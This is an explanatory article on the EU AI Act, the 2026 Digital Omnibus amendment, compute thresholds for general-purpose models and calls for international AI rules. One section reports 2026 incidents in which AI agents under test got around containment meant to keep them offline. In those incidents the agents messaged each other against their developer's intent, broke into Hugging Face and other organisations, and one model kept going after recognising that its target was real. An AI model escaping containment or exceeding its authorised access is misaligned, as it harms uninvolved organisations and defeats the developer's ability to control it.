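# European AI regulation and proposals for international rules on advanced AI

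## What is being regulated, and why rules are sought at two levels

AI regulation consists of the laws, agreements and technical norms by which governments try to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the most extensive binding AI law. It covers products from toys to hiring software, and since 2 August 2026 the EU has been able to enforce it against the developers of the most capable AI models. No comparable binding rules apply worldwide, though in 2026 a number of heads of government, scientists and company chiefs called for international rules.

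### Models, systems and computing power

An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers that a computer has tuned on text, images or other data until it can produce useful output. A *system* is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025).

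A *general-purpose AI model* is the Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products. For example, the models behind ChatGPT and Claude can each translate a contract and write a computer program. *Frontier AI* has no single legal definition, but politicians and researchers use it for the most capable models at a given time. Today's frontier models are mostly general-purpose, but many general-purpose models are small or old and worry regulators much less. The Act has a separate category for the most capable models. A summary by the European Parliament (2024) describes stricter requirements for models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm from what the most advanced models can do.

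Capability is hard to measure in advance, so regulators often use something they can count, which is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, a single step such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is often confused with FLOP but usually means operations per second.) The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A single chip performing a million billion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips would need less than two weeks. More training compute has generally meant a more capable model, but the relation is loose because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute.

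### Four kinds of rule

Proposals for governing these models differ a good deal in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who breaks them.

A *binding law* applies to people and companies whether or not they agree with it, and an authority can punish those who break it. The AI Act is a binding law that sets one framework for all EU countries, as the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) explains. Developers of general-purpose models that breach it can face restricted access to the EU market and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). For a firm with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. The heaviest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for practices that the Act bans outright. Since 2 December 2026, these have included placing on the market AI systems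 that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

A *treaty* binds the states that join it. It affects companies only indirectly, usually after their own government has passed a law to carry it out. The treaty's text determines the consequences of a breach, which might be arbitration or the loss of some benefit. There is no world police force to collect a fine, and a state can refuse to join or can withdraw, as North Korea announced it was doing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

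When a government or company makes a *voluntary commitment*, the main penalty for breaking it is damage to its reputation. Examples include Microsoft's draft code of conduct for frontier models, of 14 September 2026, and a statement a week later in which the EU and 20 countries, without the United States or China, called for international oversight of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* mentions both.

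A *technical standard* is a document in which specialists set out how to do something, such as test a system or keep records about it. Standards are not binding on their own, but a law can give them legal effect. EU law does this through *harmonised standards*. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Late standards can therefore delay a law that depends on them. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its recitals cite the late harmonised standards as one reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

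Voluntary and binding rules can also overlap. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but the duties it spells out are law and bind model developers whether or not they sign it.

### Who makes EU law

Three institutions matter for the AI Act. The European Commission is the EU's executive. It drafts and proposes laws, and for general-purpose models it also enforces them, through a department called the AI Office. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the national governments sit, then have to adopt the same text. (The European Council is another body again. It brings together the heads of state and government, who set general direction; in October 2020 they asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI.)

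The process can be slow. The AI Act took a little over three years to go from the Commission's proposal to the Council's final vote, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament and the Council first had to settle their own positions, which Parliament did in June 2023, six months after the Council, according to a chronology by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank. Their negotiators then reached a deal after three days of "marathon" talks in December 2023. The Digital Omnibus was much faster, taking just over seven months from the Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*) to the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026.

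### The incidents of summer 2026

Much of the urgency behind the 2026 proposals comes from a series of incidents in which AI models being tested for hacking ability got into the computers of real organisations unconnected to the tests.

The largest incident involved OpenAI, whose AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, on 11 July 2026. An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps with software tools, without a person approving each step. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers over several days and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself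 and for the world.

Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them for the work. The company could remove non-public information from their text, but they write that they disclose any removal important to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had detected and handled the break-in.

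That part of the story comes from OpenAI. In late May, more than a month before the attack, a team inside the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much of this was going on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the technical report as a record of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

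OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to search its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations in all. The earliest cases dated from April. Three models were involved, of which the oldest carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic attributed the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to a fault in the models. It later reported a fourth incident.

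On 5 August, Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed to a configuration error. Fortune (2026) attributed the mistake to Irregular, an outside firm that runs security tests for AI developers and had also worked on the Anthropic tests. Google's case was the last to become public, although it happened in May, when Gemini models entered the systems of three companies, again in tests by Irregular. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Google said the model stopped in all three instances.

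Anthropic, Meta and Google had models on machines that were online by mistake, whereas large numbers of OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them offline. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. That model was comparable in scale to the company's GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size alone would hardly have shown that it was the more dangerous of the two.

### Why national rules may not be enough

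Rules are sought above the national level because companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China, build the most capable models, while people nearly everywhere use them. A government elsewhere can regulate what firms sell on its territory, but it has no inspectors where the models are trained. A model running on servers in one country can also easily do harm in another, for example by reaching a hospital's or a bank's computers. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he backed the September statement because the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards will need international cooperation.

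Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a similar point in November when she warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports her warning and a second argument from Brussels, about competition. If rival firms are racing, each has a reason to release a powerful model before testing it properly, and a country that slows only its own firms may give foreign firms the lead. Common rules would remove some of the disadvantage of being cautious.

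The summer's incidents clearly show that harm can pass from a developer to organisations that never agreed to take part in a test. They are weaker evidence that harm crosses borders, because Anthropic named neither the three organisations nor their countries. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, according to a report that Uuk summarises, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected. EU law entitles it to an answer, whereas a small country without such a law would have to rely on the companies' goodwill or on its allies.

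### The case for leaving it to national law and company practice

All four developers in the summer's incidents are American, so a single legislature could have set rules for them all. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) took roughly this approach in an August 2026 letter on the Meta incident, calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. A national law has courts and penalties behind it from the first day, while a treaty takes years to negotiate and may end up with neither.

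Defenders of company practice can point to the same events. Anthropic reviewed its own records without being asked by a regulator, stopped its cyber tests on the day it found signs of trouble and told the organisations it could reach. Irregular says it has fixed the known problems on its side. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety measures had worked. If the trouble came mostly from sloppy test set-ups, better engineering may do more good than diplomacy.

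Others distrust the people asking for restraint. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower development, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, answered that such calls came from leading firms that wanted everyone behind them to slow down. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few Silicon Valley companies setting the standard for everyone and dismissed numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction as guesswork. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) quotes both men and Donald Trump, who called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a hoax. Trump has said he worries more about the United States losing its lead over China. Gomez fits this group only in part, because he objects to companies coordinating among themselves and wants a process that includes more parties.

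The record on company practice is also less reassuring than the companies' summaries of it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and might never have known without its disclosure. Google kept quiet for about four months, until a newspaper found out. OpenAI had early signs in May but did not connect them. A disclosure law would address some of these problems. For these four firms, a national law would be enough if the United States passed it, but the US president rejects limits on AI development. Other governments can wait for the United States to act, use their own markets as leverage, or seek an agreement that the United States might one day join. The EU has been pursuing the last two options.

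### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act | Council of the EU |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council settles its negotiating position | Council of the EU |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament settles its negotiating position | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional agreement | Council of the EU |
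| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act | Future of Privacy Forum |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council gives final approval | Council of the EU |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans start to apply | Legal 500 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply | Legal 500 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI | *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* |
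| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says that its agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | Legal 500 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models | Legal 500 |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |
| 21 September 2026 | The EU and 20 countries call for international oversight of frontier AI | The Straits Times |
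| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images starts to apply | The Brussels Times |

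## How the AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk

Most of the AI Act is product-safety law, structured like the EU's rules for toys and lifts. Before selling a product, a manufacturer has to meet certain requirements, document that it has met them, and attach the CE mark to declare that it has. Afterwards, it has to keep watching for faults. The Act applies this approach to software, with requirements that depend on what the software is for. A company that sells image-recognition software for sorting holiday photographs has almost no duties, but it has many if it sells the same software for picking strangers out of a crowd.

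*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text of the Act, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system professionally.

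Providers have some say in which risk class their products fall into, but customers can change the class too. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants gives it a high-risk purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so the Act puts separate duties on their developers.

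### Banned practices

Article 5 lists practices that the Act forbids outright. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- *social scoring*, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them unjustifiably badly
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
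- building facial-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition (and similar identification) by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a kidnapping victim

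Many of these have to be judged case by case, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The regulator adds that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines are not binding.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both apply to a provider whose system is meant to produce such material. They also apply to a provider whose system was built for something else if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes, and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards against this. The maker of a general image generator can therefore comply by filtering requests,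 checking outputs and correcting misuse that people report. A deployer breaks either ban only by using a system to make the material on purpose, not by producing it accidentally. The first ban excludes cartoonish depictions, and the second has an exception for work such as police investigations and testing a system's safeguards.

The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €700,000. The Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, but only for lesser breaches.

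Authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the bans about a year after they took effect, and that responsibility for enforcement was divided among many national bodies. Some companies may have dropped forbidden products on their own, but the absence of cases doesn't show how many.

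### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk for one of two reasons. The first is its role in a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. For example, software that decides when a lift's emergency brake engages is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed this class by stating that software used only for convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

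Annex III lists uses instead of products. An unofficial *EU AI Act Annex III high risk AI categories sector guide* summarises its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The concern is often rights more than physical injury, because a program that refuses someone a loan or a university place can do harm without malfunctioning.

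Article 6(3) has an exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as one that only organizes files before a person makes a decision. The provider must write down why the exception applies and register the system. The exception does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

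The requirements are mainly in Articles 9 to 17 of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024). The provider starts with *risk management*. It identifies how the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then reduces those risks, tests the system against metrics it chose beforehand, and repeats the process for as long as the system is in use.

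The next requirement is *data quality*. Training and testing data must be relevant, representative enough for the purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for biases. Checking whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, for example, requires knowing who belongs to it, which is information the provider would not normally be allowed to handle. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Anyone who uses the permission must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

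The *technical documentation* describes how the system works and why it meets the requirements, in enough detail for an authority to check. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The system must also keep automatic logs, and the provider must tell the deployer in written instructions what the system can and cannot do.

*Human oversight* depends partly on the system's design. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also says they should remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Whether a tired employee will actually overrule a score after hundreds of cases in a day depends mostly on the deployer.

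Before selling the system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that it has met all these requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this check itself. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for the work. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the existing product law, which often involves an outside body.

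The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For most Annex III systems, the provider also registers the system in an EU database so that authorities and the public can see what is on sale.

*Monitoring after sale* means collecting information on how the system performs in use and correcting problems. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition in the text from Osborne Clarke includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A substantial modification of the system requires a new conformity assessment. Breaches of most of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

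### Why late standards mattered

The requirement that data be sufficiently representative gives an engineer little to build from, because it leaves open whom the data should represent and how to measure that. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations, where specialists, many of them from industry, draft the text. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. A provider may prove compliance some other way, but it then bears more of the cost and the legal risk.

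The Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they were not ready in time. Product law allows some manufacturers to assess their own products. Under Article 43, as amended by the Omnibus, they may do so for a product with high-risk AI only if they have applied harmonised standards covering all the AI requirements, or *common specifications*, which the Commission can write as a substitute. Without either, these manufacturers would have had to pay a notified body, and the approval of those bodies was also running late.

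### Transparency duties and everything else

Article 50 applies to systems that might deceive people, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. A deployer that publishes a *deepfake*, a convincing fake of a real person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. A similar rule covers AI-written text on matters of public interest if no editor has taken responsibility for it. Deployers must also tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data.

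These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to introduce the machine-readable marks.

The large majority of AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into none of these classes. The unofficial guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* describes AI literacy as the only duty the Act imposes for them. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is milder than the original wording that aimed to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

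### An example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a software firm sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to fill warehouse jobs. The program is clearly on the high-risk list. Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* (2026) quotes the entry in Annex III, which includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications". The exception in Article 6(3) would not apply, because ranking people on their personal data is profiling.

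The software firm is the provider. If it trained the program on ten years of hiring decisions, it must check whether those decisions favoured, for example, men without career breaks, and correct the program if they did. It must document how the ranking works, log the program's operation and design the screen so that a recruiter can see the limits of a score and disregard it. The firm can do the conformity assessment itself. It then attaches the CE mark, registers the program and monitors its performance. If the firm finds that the program has been rejecting women unlawfully, it probably has to report this as a serious incident.

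The supermarket chain is the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary on the Commission's help site, the chain must follow the system's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, manage the data it feeds in, and keep logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them. It must also inform staff and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to *Deployer obligations*, guidance from RTR, the Austrian telecoms and media regulator. A rejected applicant who believes the decision harmed their health, safety or rights can demand a clear explanation of the system's role in it. The chain does not have to give the applicant the system's code or have a person redo the whole selection.

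For both companies, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. But if the firm first sells the program before then and never significantly changes its design, the duties may not apply to it even after that date. Data-protection and discrimination laws already apply to both companies. Programs that judge employees' moods from their faces are also already illegal, and have been since February 2025.

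### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus only weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over Annex I delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes made after the deal as mainly technical and gives 24 July as the publication date, three days before the law took effect.

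| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks, generative systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
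| National *regulatory sandboxes* (supervised test schemes) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Part of the Annex I dispute concerned products that would fall under both the AI Act and existing product law. The final law largely takes machinery out of the AI Act and requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where existing product law already gives as much protection as the AI Act, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

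The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. National authorities still supervise most AI systems, but the Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. There are exceptions, including for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, police and courts. If OpenAI sold a CV-screening program built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI. If a start-up sold a rival program built on the same model, a national authority would supervise the start-up. A national authority would also supervise the supermarket chain, whichever program it bought.

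The amendment weakened the wording of the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. An unofficial summary, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, is therefore not quite right when it states that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

### For and against the delay

In Recital 40 of the Omnibus, one of the numbered reasons at the start of the law, the legislators argue that standards, other guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified. In a July 2025 open letter, over forty companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had called for a longer pause of two years. Fairness is another argument for delay, since a small firm can hardly afford to guess what a missing standard will require and then rebuild its product when the standard arrives.

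Opponents thought the lateness was a poor reason to leave people unprotected. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights, attacked the Commission's wider digital simplification package as a rollback of fundamental rights. On this view, the delay harms people such as rejected job applicants, even though the institutions were at fault. Firms that had prepared for August 2026 also gain nothing from doing so, and they may prepare less diligently for the next deadline.

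The rule for systems already on sale strengthens the opponents' case against the 16-month delay. If a provider lawfully sells a single unit before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A later start date therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Commercial software changes often, so many products will eventually come under the rules, but providers now have a reason to avoid any change that counts as significant.

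The shortage of notified bodies is a good argument for delaying the rules on medical devices, but not those on CV-screening software, whose providers would assess themselves anyway. For that software, the argument for delay is that standards are missing and national authorities are not fully set up. The Commission had proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, with the present dates as the latest possible ones. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead. This gives companies certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready, unless the legislators intervene again.

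### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by armies, intelligence services or private contractors. A targeting system made only for an army is therefore exempt, but a company that sells the same video-analysis software to an army and a police force must comply for the police version. EU countries insisted on keeping control of national security, which is largely outside the EU's powers anyway.

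The Act also does not cover systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, or people using AI privately. It exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the transparency duties.

The events of summer 2026 made the exclusion in Article 2(8) the most awkward one. It covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers writing a product-safety law could reasonably assume that a product does little harm to the public before anyone sells it. But the Hugging Face break-in began as a test, and the most damaging model was one that OpenAI never meant to release. Read literally, the exclusion could cover much of that episode. A regulator might answer that it stopped being a laboratory test once the agents reached other people's servers, but the article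 was plainly not written for accidental escapes.

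## What the EU requires of developers of the most capable models

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, which makes it hard to place in a law that classifies products by purpose. The same model might end up in a recipe app and in a program that screens asylum claims, and its developer may never learn of either. If only the makers of finished products had duties, they would be responsible for a model that they did not train and usually cannot fix.

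The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no duties for developers of the most capable models. The Council added some in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, by extending parts of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems. Parliament preferred separate duties for the models themselves. In the autumn of 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with codes of conduct, partly out of concern for young European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The compromise of December 2023 became Chapter V of the Act. The chapter puts modest duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on the few whose models could pose a systemic risk.

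Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and a model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military. Its example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. That skill seems to have come from the model's general ability to understand and change code, so a statement of the model's intended purpose would have given little warning of it.

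### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the lighter duties. Every provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Without this information, a company that makes an exam-marking program, for example, would struggle to write the documentation required for its own high-risk product.

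Article 53 also requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting the notices by which rightholders reserve their works from automated copying. The provider must publish a summary of what it trained the model on, using a template from the AI Office. Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market.

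Developers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the public summary, because releasing a model's parameters reveals little about the data behind it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence does not count as open if it forbids commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

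The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no compute threshold, so the Commission's guidelines supply one. A model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. Developers use about this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. A chess program or a speech-transcription model trained with ten times as much compute still falls outside Chapter V, because it can do only one kind of task. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

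### The extra duties for systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a non-profit's online copy of the Act, gives in full. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that could come from developing, selling or using the model
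- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders

A model belongs in this category if it has *high-impact capabilities*, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as models improve. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

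Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change this threshold.

### Working out the compute

For the most common kind of large language model, the European Commission's guidelines give an approximation that needs only two numbers:

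training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that make up the model, and a *token* is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token during training. It uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the model's prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters.

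Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

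The total also has to include the compute used for other work that makes the model more capable, such as fine-tuning (further training for particular skills) and generating artificial training data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore cross the threshold if this extra work took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the compute used in the main training run. The total does not include safety tests, failed experiments, or the training of a larger model that the developer uses to teach a smaller one (*distillation*).

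Developers may use another method, such as calculating from the number of chips and their running time, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers usually know beforehand, because they reserve computing capacity for a large training run months ahead. Under the guidelines, they should therefore estimate the total training compute before the run begins and notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the method.

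The provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The provider carries the burden of proof and would normally need to show, with actual or forecast test results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model harmless. In its view, the risk remains and Article 55 requires such safeguards anyway. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. They stop if the Commission agrees, but it can reverse its decision if the facts change or the provider left something out.

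The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if nobody has notified it of the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, a law firm's copy of the annex, lists the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, autonomy, access to tools and reach. Reach is presumed to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

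### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have trained, for instance by fine-tuning them on legal documents, and the European Commission does not want each of them to count as the provider of a new model. Its guidelines therefore treat a company as a new provider only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

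For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the limit. Hardly anyone does this today, and the Commission says the rule is meant mainly for the future. A company that crosses the limit also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was subject to them. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead (about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP).

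The rule works well for the company with the legal documents but badly for someone who trains a powerful open model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which needs only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still treat such a person as a provider, because the underlying test also covers significant changes in systemic risk and the one-third limit is only indicative. But someone who relied on the limit would conclude that they had no duties.

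### Is compute a good measure of danger?

The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023, when only a few models came near it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and governments. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about AI risks, also supported a revision. In February 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission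 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

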